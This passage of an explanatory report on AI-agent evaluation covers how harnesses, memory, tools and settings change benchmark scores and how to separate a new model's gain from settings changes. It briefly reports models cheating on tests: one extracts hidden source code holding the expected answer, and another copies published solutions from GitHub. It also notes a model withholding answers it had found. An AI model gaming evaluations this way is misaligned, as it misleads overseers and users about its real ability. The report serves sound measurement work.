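A new model can improve much more on tasks with checkable answers than on other tasks, partly because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. This works well for code and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

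Measurement is getting harder partly because long tasks are expensive to time. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too, as Faisal notes, and the best models' horizons depend heavily on the longest tasks. New tasks also become too easy sooner than they used to. If a suite's longest tasks are four times the best model's horizon, that horizon will reach them in about seven months at the current rate.

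People have to grade the answers to judgement tasks, and they may disagree. METR also has only a few of these tasks, which makes a trend difficult to establish. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Time horizons are measured on one organisation's tasks, most of them in software. Measuring a new model's improvement in areas such as web browsing or customer service requires other benchmarks, whose published scores are often hard to compare. Kapoor and colleagues chose nine agent benchmarks and checked who had already run which models on them. They found only two on which anyone had used the same harness for four or more of the models on their list. For most of the benchmarks, the difference between an old model's published score and a new one's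 could easily have come from a change of harness.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests nine models on benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. For most benchmarks, the team used a harness that earlier researchers had built for that benchmark, and on three they also tried a general-purpose harness. The leaderboard's software spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts the time from weeks to hours. It also records every call to a model and what the call cost. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, less than $2 each.

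The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but their costs still show why accuracy alone is an incomplete result. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, though o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

The team also found it hard to be sure of testing the same model twice. Some providers replaced the model behind a name without telling customers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different providers, could by default supply versions of a model whose numbers were stored at different precisions under one name. A tester who reruns an old model a few months later may therefore get a different score without changing anything.

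The same prompt can also affect models differently. The prompt for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but declined to answer because it was not confident the information was sufficient, which lowered its accuracy. These failures came from a propensity to withhold answers, and only someone who read the logs could have distinguished them from failures to find the answer.

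### Messy work and missing context

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clearly stated goals and results that a program can check. Most jobs are messier, since they involve other people and no program can judge the outcome. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, it found that their performance dropped substantially when it graded the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Code can pass every test and still be too poorly organised for a colleague to maintain.

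The people METR times come to each task like a new employee or a freelancer, without the context that someone on the project would have, so they probably take longer than an insider would. A two-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work. Horizon lengths also differ greatly between fields, although METR found similar exponential growth in other domains.

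Recent tests on real work suggest these gaps are large. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though the two in the title lead its index of AI capabilities. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check.

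The investor and author Ramez Naam estimates 80% horizons from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Faisal gives these estimates as about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. These ratios are rough because Naam compares the company data with horizons he extrapolated from a different index, not with METR's own measurements of the same models, and because some of the tasks that employees assign may be impossible. He also argues that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. If he is right, a new model's gain on a benchmark can overstate the gain its users will see at work, even if the tester makes no mistakes.

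A careful evaluation also takes time. METR says its thousand or so runs should in theory finish in about a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs. METR can sometimes start before a model is public. If it starts on launch day, many customers are deciding whether to switch before there is a time horizon to compare with the developer's claims and the first reviews. Some models wait much longer, because METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to test every release. In 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

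## How much of the score comes from the software around the model?

In 2026, testers found that changing only the harness moved a model's score by less than one percentage point on some programming tasks and by more than 80 points on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

### Astra under two harnesses

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based puzzles on a grid, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions a model takes compared with people, so a model that solves a game by trying everything scores lower than one that understands it. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the benchmark, publishes 25 of the games. It scores new models on a separate "semi-private" set, which it sends only to companies that agree not to retain the data.

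ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes running Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, with no tools for running code. The model can carry notes from one turn to the next, but it has to decide what to write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer built for managing long conversations. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and replace a long history with a shorter version, a process OpenAI calls *compaction*. The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run.

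| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

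At every effort level, Astra scored higher and cost less to run with the adapter than in the standard harness. The score gap was 35.9 points at max effort and 80.5 points at low effort. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, highlights the result with effort set to none. Astra scored 96.7% at that setting with the adapter, 34 points more than at max effort in the standard harness.

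Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to max increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness. With the adapter, effort made little difference, and all six scores fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. Someone who tested Astra only with the adapter would conclude that it barely needs to reason to play these games.

ARC Prize runs each setup only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Chance may also partly explain why Astra did better at none than at low in the standard harness. But it can't plausibly explain a gap of more than 35 points in the same direction at all six levels.

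Extra computation doesn't explain the gap either. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses.

### What the standard harness discarded

OpenAI had already worked out much of the mechanism on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.4%. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI's staff, since the model had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes what they found when they read the records of Sol's games.

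First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol's context still included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness used *rolling truncation*, deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the record of Sol's early moves was lost too.

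Suppose that on move 12 the model works out that a switch opens any door of the same colour. On move 13 it can still see that it pressed the switch and how the grid looked before and after, but it has lost the conclusion unless it wrote it in a note. A few hundred moves later, the record of move 12 may be gone too. Retained reasoning keeps the conclusion in the prompt, and compaction can preserve the rule in a summary long after the original messages are gone.

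OpenAI turned both settings on and ran Sol on the public games. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level.

Retained reasoning seems to be only part of the explanation. In the bottom row of Astra's table, where effort is set to "none", the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting does what its name implies, the model had little or no private reasoning to retain, so most of the increase must have come from how the adapter handles the rest of the history.

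A model can take good notes to partly make up for a harness that doesn't keep its history. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, and ARC Prize found its notes more precise and denser than other models'. These notes probably account for some of Astra's lead over Sol in the standard harness. Note-taking is a real ability, but users rarely depend on it in products that keep the history for the model.

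### Adding a computer

The standard harness also excludes tools. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), says the developer Jeremy Berman instead gave Claude Opus 5 a Claude Code environment with no internet access, a command for taking game actions, and a file recording everything that had happened so far. His prompt contained no advice about the games and did not suggest writing programs.

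Opus 5 wrote 269 of them anyway, totaling nearly 12,700 lines. It wrote code to read the grid in all 25 public games, and for nine of them it built a working simulator where it could try moves without using any in the real game. It cleared 24 games on the first try and scored 96.2%, at a total cost of $540. Its official score, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), was 30.2%. The official score comes from the semi-private games, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the difference in games is unlikely to account for a 66-point gap.

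Berman's log file also gave the model a memory, so his result does not separate the effect of the tools from that of memory. Sol's scores help separate them because they all come from the public games. Sol scored 13.3% in the standard harness, 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and 73.7% in Codex with Berman's setup at a slightly lower effort level. Memory alone roughly tripled the score, and a place to write and run code then seems to have nearly doubled it.

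In a separate test, ARC Prize also let Astra write code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize does not treat the result as a score for the model alone, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

### Which harness should count?

ARC Prize argues for a minimal interface because people can put their own intelligence into a harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The makers had done the part of the task that the benchmark is meant to measure. ARC Prize adds that a truly general AI should be able to learn a new game without such help.

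OpenAI argues that a harness without memory tests a configuration its customers seldom use. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning in the conversation history, and ChatGPT and Codex run with both retained reasoning and compaction on. It therefore advises people comparing models to rely on evaluations that use the same settings as its products. This advice favours OpenAI, but the Duke result doesn't count against it, because neither setting contains information about the games.

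François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted this distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, while allowing general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company's model runs with different settings, but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

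It was already in doubt whether the standard harness treated the models equally. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older type of interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, Claude got more help than Sol from the same test code. Even using the same interface for every company can favor one company's models.

The Decoder's own headline comparison had a similar flaw. It put Sol's 38.3% ahead of Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol played the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 played the semi-private games with the standard harness.

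ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them. The adapter is closer to the default for someone who uses ChatGPT or Codex. A programmer who builds an agent on OpenAI's older interface, or never turns on the two settings, may unknowingly get something closer to the standard harness.

Labels only help if people repeat them. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, an apparent gain of 92 points, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the gain was 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had made the mixed comparison without mentioning the harness. Willison was more careful and gave both of Astra's scores with their costs, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) put the lower score first.

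The published score of 99.9% is the best of six single runs and matches the run at high effort. TNW found that a draft of OpenAI's launch post, which journalists received under embargo, gave 98.6%, which matches the adapter score at max effort. A difference of 1.3 points between two single runs is probably not meaningful.

By November the choice of harness mattered less for ranking the best models on this benchmark, because they all scored close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Smaller models were still far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%.

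### Smaller differences on programming tasks

ARC-AGI-3's standard harness provides unusually little. Coding harnesses normally keep a history and let the agent run commands, and swapping one for another often changes scores much less than changing the harness does on ARC-AGI-3.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled comparison on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a cleaned-up benchmark of 642 tasks from real software projects. They tested three models with downloadable weights in three harnesses, with one attempt per task. The simplest harness, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

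The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of model explained only 2.7%. Most of the variation came from the tasks themselves and from differences between runs. The models also solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which left little room for a harness to help. These small shares don't mean that the choice of model or harness hardly matters. Inkling, for example, failed nearly twice as many tasks in Pi (15.9%) as in OpenCode (8.4%).

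The software around the model could change token use more than accuracy. Kimi K3 scored 96.0% in Pi, using 1.3 million tokens per solved task, and 97.5% in mini-swe-agent, using 2.6 million. GLM-5.3 used about the same number of tokens per solved task in all three programs.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two Chinese models on 50 command-line tasks in three harnesses with nearly identical system prompts. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. The harnesses differed far more in token use, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

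That ratio needs some caution because Goose may be leaving out text that the other two harnesses count. Its total for Qwen works out at about 13,500 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or roughly 750 tokens a turn, which looks too low for a harness that resends the whole conversation at every step. Goose reports only a single total, while the other two report prompt, output and cached tokens. Vats and Golev list accounting among the possible causes but consider the ratio robust. Between OpenCode and OpenHands, which count tokens the same way, the ratio was 1.4 for one model and 1.8 for the other.

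The harnesses also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two harnesses with the same pass rate can therefore need different amounts of supervision.

In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial harnesses do better than these, as might be expected given how much work has gone into them. It ran the test because some people suspected that its time horizons were too low. METR had originally measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and then looks at the result. It had measured GPT-5 with Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest several actions, other copies rate them, and the harness carries out only the best. METR then measured Opus 4.5 again in Claude Code and GPT-5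 again in Codex.

To judge the difference, METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have done worse, but this difference was not statistically significant either. METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, in case the smaller budget was limiting its performance, but the horizon barely changed.

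One likely reason is that companies build these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report and an offer to do more, such as saving the changes to the project's history, although no user was there to reply. METR also compared each product with whichever of its own two harnesses did better with that model in preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The uncertainty around these horizons is wide enough that the test could have missed a moderate difference, and METR concludes only that the difference probably isn't huge.

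### Two cases with large gaps

The same model, Opus 4.5, also scored much higher in Claude Code on another benchmark, CORE-Bench. This benchmark gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper, and the agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the standard harness that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team had built for the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the compiler project at Anthropic, then tried the model in Claude Code, and it scored 78%. The team checked his result and published scores for three other models in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

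| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Whether Opus 4.5 scores higher than Opus 4.1 depends on the harness. It scored 9 points lower in CORE-Agent but about 36 points higher in Claude Code. A tester who kept CORE-Agent, the standard harness, would have reported that Anthropic's new model was worse than the old one, even though keeping the standard harness is normally the careful choice.

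Carlini also found errors in the grading, and correcting them raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. This second increase did not come from the harness. Many of the errors had gone unnoticed because weaker agents rarely got far enough to have a correct answer marked wrong.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA, whose questions require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question, and turned reasoning off for every model to limit costs. The first harness was ReAct. In the second, the model planned, acted and rated its own progress in three separate roles. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

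The 28-point gap is for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role harness. This excludes runs that a software fault interrupted. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The true gap is probably in between. The fault doesn't reflect the quality of the harness, so counting those runs as failures is too harsh. However, the fault occurred when Anthropic's service reported an error in fetching a web page, and questions that lead an agent to such pages may well be harder than average. If so, excluding those runs makes the planning harnesses look better than they are.

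ReAct also had different tools from the other two. It had an interactive web browser instead of their search tool, and it had no text editor. Some of the 28 points may therefore be due to the tools and some to the way the harness organised the work. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of how the work was organised, and some of the gaps are still large. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% on the harder questions with three roles and 86% when it planned first. The small model Haiku 4.5 got only 23% of the easier questions right when it planned first, and did far better in either of the other harnesses.

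### Why the results disagree

Missing memory or tools best explain the largest gaps. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 had neither, and scores rose by tens of points when testers restored them. In the programming comparisons, every harness had a command line, which lets an agent read, search and edit files without special tools. Files also serve as memory. An agent that forgets what it learned about a program can reopen the code and rerun the tests, but an agent in the middle of a puzzle game can't look up what it learned from an earlier move. A missing feature therefore matters less when the task offers another way to do the same thing.

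A tool can also raise a score without making the agent any better at the work. Zhang and colleagues cite a 9.5-point gap for Opus 4.5 on the original SWE-Bench Pro, where it solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Dan and colleagues found that on this version of the benchmark, a leading model with internet access had copied the published solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. If one harness made the web easier to reach than another, part of the gap between their scores could come from access to the answers.

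The leaderboard team suggests two possible causes of the CORE-Bench result, which missing features don't obviously explain. Anthropic may have tuned its Claude 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

The evidence for tuning is mixed. As tuning would predict, both 4.5 models gained a lot from Claude Code and Opus 4.1 scored lower with it. But Sonnet 4, from the older generation, gained 14 points. METR also found no advantage for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, though tuning should have helped there too. The simplest explanation for both results is that CORE-Agent was a poor harness for Opus 4.5 and ReAct was a good one. That fits the second hypothesis, since ReAct is a plain loop with few instructions that could interfere. Someone could test this by deleting CORE-Agent's instructions and running Opus 4.5 again.

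Training probably matters more when a harness removes something the model has learned to rely on. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning visible, so they have had little practice working in a harness that deletes it. A model trained without access to its earlier reasoning should lose less in the standard harness, but none of these tests compared the two kinds of model.

The kind of task also matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The estimated agreement was 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, and 0.85 for CORE-Bench. The uncertainty ranges are wide but don't overlap.

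CORE-Bench can come out as the stable benchmark despite what happened to Opus 4.5 because this kind of measure summarises many models, and it can be high even if two of them swap ranks. Someone deciding whether to upgrade cares only about the old model and the new one, so a benchmark's good overall reliability gives them little assurance about how those two compare.

Programming scores can also depend heavily on the harness. Zhang and colleagues cite swings of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on a small coding benchmark in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Some of these swings may reflect harnesses that didn't work properly with a particular model, a problem the leaderboard's team encountered repeatedly.

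Small samples account for much of the remaining disagreement. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored between 40% and 67% across four harnesses on 15 simulated customer-service tasks, a difference of only four tasks. When the tester reran another model with nothing changed, its score went from 73% to 87%. If GPT-4o had the same 53% chance of success on every task in every harness, the best and worst of four scores would still differ by more than 25 points on average. Chance differences are smaller than this in practice because real tasks vary in difficulty. The ReAct harness came last for all three models tested, which hints at a real effect, but 15 tasks are too few to measure it.

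Tests with more tasks give more precise results. The largest difference in Vats and Golev's 50-task study was 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18. On the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, the interval for GLM-5.3 in mini-swe-agent and Pi is less than 4 points wide. Many claims about harnesses rest on gaps of 5 or 10 points, which a 50-task test can barely distinguish from zero. The gaps on ARC-AGI-3 and CORE-Bench are far too large to dismiss as noise.

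### Do better models depend less on the harness?

If newer models depended less on the harness, the problem would shrink by itself, and some results point that way. Guo and colleagues collected scores on SWE-bench, an older programming benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, different teams ran these tests under different conditions, and the newer models were tested with fewer harnesses.

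Starace also predicted, before he collected his data, that the gap between the best and worst harness would shrink as models became more capable. On the easier questions it did, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the most capable of the three. On the harder questions, with interrupted runs excluded, the gap was largest for Opus, at 28 points, compared with 26 for Haiku and 22 for Sonnet. A strong model can answer an easy question in almost any harness, but it may need a good harness to answer a hard one. In CORE-Bench, too, the newest model had the most to gain from a change of harness.

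A standard harness can therefore go out of date. The leaderboard's team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely connected, so one harness could serve every model. After the CORE-Bench result, they began to consider matching harnesses to particular models. This would reveal more of a new model's ability but make it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

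## How can a new model's gain be separated from a change in its settings?

Developers often update a model and its harness, the software around it, on the same day. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also updated the Codex harness to make the agent faster at using a computer. OpenAI reported that, with both changes, Codex finished tasks on the browsing benchmark Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as it had with GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that runs Astra in its own harness gets only the part of the speed-up that comes from the model, and the 1.9 figure doesn't show how large that part is. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish Sol's speed in the updated harness or Astra's speed in the old one.

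### Four scores instead of two

A tester can separate a new model's gain from the effect of new settings by running both the old and new models under both the old and new settings, on the same tasks. "Settings" here means everything other than the model that can change a score on those tasks, namely the harness, system prompt, effort and budget.

| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | A | B |
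| New model | C | D |

The *gain at fixed settings* is C − A under the old settings and D − B under the new ones. The *gain as shipped* is D − A, the difference for a customer who accepts every update. The *interaction* is (D − B) − (C − A), which is how much larger the gain is under the new settings than under the old.

The default gain is the gain at fixed settings if "default" means a standard harness, and the gain as shipped if it means the developer's own product. Launch announcements often give only A and D, which is enough to calculate the gain as shipped but not the other two quantities.

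Astra's launch post includes all four scores for one safety test. OpenAI ran each model with and without Auto-review, a Codex safeguard that can refuse an agent's actions, and measured how often the model caused a bad outcome on computer tasks chosen to provoke one.

| | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

From Sol without Auto-review to Astra with it, the rate fell by 20.2 points. If we change the model first, Astra accounts for 19.6 of those points and Auto-review for 0.6. If we turn on Auto-review first, it accounts for 17.7 points and Astra for only 2.5. Both calculations are correct. Astra and Auto-review seem to prevent many of the same errors, so whichever we count first gets the credit. The gap between the two answers, 17.1 points, is the size of the interaction. (OpenAI says its research setup is simpler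 than the one in Codex, so the two columns may differ in more than Auto-review.)

One way to divide the credit is to average each change's gain over the two orders in which the changes could be made, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives Astra about 11 points and Auto-review about 9. But a user who already had Auto-review on gained only 2.5 points from the new model, and a user who never turns it on gained 19.6. When the interaction is this large, it is better to report both gains and the settings for each.

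### The missing score on ARC-AGI-3

On ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the same harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter. Sol's score with the adapter is not public. If we change the model first and then add the adapter, the model accounts for 54.9 points of the 92.1-point gain and the adapter for 37.2.

To do the calculation in the other order, counting the adapter first, we would need Sol's score with the adapter. ARC Prize's results table, with entries up to 20 November, still listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, with no adapter score. OpenAI ran Sol with equivalent settings only on the public games, where those settings raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The table below shows how the credit would change with different values of the missing score.

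| Sol's semi-private score with the adapter, if it were | Adapter's share | Astra's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% (tripled, roughly as on the public games) | 14.7 | 77.4 | +22.5 |
| 32.8% (25 points higher, as on the public games) | 25.0 | 67.1 | +12.2 |
| 45.0% | 37.2 | 54.9 | 0 |
| 53.3% (15 points above its public score) | 45.5 | 46.6 | −8.3 |

The last row comes from ARC Prize's testing policy, which treats public and semi-private scores as in good agreement if they are within 15 points of each other. Under the policy, semi-private scores should be higher, because the public games are harder. In the standard harness, Sol's public score was higher than its semi-private score, so the public result is a poor guide to the missing semi-private one.

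So even the sign of the interaction is uncertain. But Astra accounts for at least half of the 92-point gain in every row, so we can conclude without the fourth score that it is a much better player than Sol.

The 37.2 points also include a change of effort, from max to high. At max effort in both harnesses, the adapter added 35.9 points.

Only ARC Prize can supply the missing result, because it controls the semi-private games. A complete comparison may be easier on the public games, since ARC Prize also ran Astra on those in both harnesses. But OpenAI did Sol's adapter run on the public games, so ideally ARC Prize would repeat it.

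### METR's 2024 experiment

In 2024, METR tried to separate the effects of training from those of harness design, using 195 tasks that ranged from repairing a server to answering science questions. It tested the GPT-4 base model, which had no post-training, and then two released versions of GPT-4. All three ran in the same basic harness, which could only run commands and Python code.

Next, METR kept the newer release, from June 2023, and improved the harness in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's own format for tool requests, then added tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at each step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best.

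| Model | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | All improvements | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training therefore added about 26 points before rounding, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best harness. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The released model in a plain harness already achieved most of the performance METR could get from it. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently for agent work. A poor harness could easily lower performance, though. With the same model, two open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

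This experiment also lacks a fourth score, because METR did not run the base model in the improved harness. METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and thought better results were likely possible. A higher score for the base model would have reduced the gain attributed to post-training.

METR ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in the same series of harnesses, which gives all four combinations for that pair. But it had developed the improvements mostly on GPT-4, so it may have overestimated the gap between the two models. The same problem arises when a developer tunes its shipped settings for the new model. The old model then scores lower under those settings than it would with equal tuning, which makes the new model's gain look larger.

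Later results showed much larger gains than METR's 8 points. Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher on CORE-Bench in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own harness, and the adapter added about as much to Astra's score. But both higher scores came from software or settings that the developer already offered its customers. A narrower version of METR's conclusion may therefore still hold, namely that it is hard to do much better than a developer's own settings, though easy to do much worse. METR's February 2026 test is consistent with this, since METR's own harnesses did about as well as Claude Code and Codex.

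Newer models have also made the scoring rule more important. When METR (2026) evaluated Sol before its release, Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness.

Suppose an old model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and one by cheating, while a new model solves 52 honestly and ten by cheating. The gain is 11 points if cheating counts as success and 2 points if it counts as failure. The scoring rule has to be the same for all four scores, and readers need to know which rule was used. METR believes that a harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a new harness could also change the result this way.

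### Model, prompt and harness on one task

Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, varied all three on one kind of scientific work. They gave agents the data, code and paper from each of eight studies of mouse brain activity. The agents had to convert the data into a common format so that a program could learn to predict what a mouse was doing or experiencing from its neurons' activity.

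The original test ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 three times each on every dataset. Two people each rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions, such as which neurons to keep. The first rater found 87% acceptable, but only 11 of the 48 runs passed every automatic check.

A single wrong decision can ruin a dataset, so it matters whether a gain is measured per decision or per task. Each run involved about 26 rated decisions. If errors were independent, increasing the share of correct decisions from 90% to 95% would raise the chance of an error-free run from 6% to 26%.

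Zhang and Branson then made three kinds of change:

- They replaced the models with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.
- They tried two other prompts. The original prompt made the agent keep a worksheet, check facts against several sources and convert a small sample first. A minimal prompt gave only the task and the output format. A revised one drew on the mistakes they had seen.
- They moved the agents from Claude Code and Codex to another harness, Terminus.

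Each condition had 24 runs. The newer models and the revised prompt both improved scores significantly. Changing the harness did not significantly affect Opus, but GPT did worse in Terminus. Opus 5 with the revised prompt had the highest mean score, 91%, but it still made errors in some runs.

Of the three prompts, the minimal one is closest to what an ordinary user would type. Prompt engineering still helped, so a default score on this task would understate what the agents could do. The 91% may be a little high for new data, because Zhang and Branson wrote the revised prompt after seeing agents fail on the same eight datasets.

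The results suggest that the harness affects GPT and Opus differently, but they don't establish it. The effect was statistically significant for GPT and not for Opus, which can happen even when the true effects are similar. To show that they differ, a tester has to compare the two effects directly.

AI judges graded these later runs against the human reference solutions, and they were strict. On the original runs, two judges both faulted 298 decisions, but the first human rater had faulted only 107 of them. Strictness does little harm to the comparison if it affects both models equally. But the judges often rejected solutions that differed from the reference only superficially, so they will underestimate a newer model's gain if it finds valid alternatives more often.

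### How precise is a difference?

When Zhang and Branson scored the finished datasets instead of the decisions, they saw similar trends, but only one comparison was statistically significant, because the datasets varied too much. A tester can remove some of this kind of variation by comparing the models task by task.

Suppose an old and a new model each try the same 200 tasks once:

| | Old model succeeds | Old model fails |
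|---|---|---|
| New model succeeds | 90 | 30 |
| New model fails | 10 | 70 |

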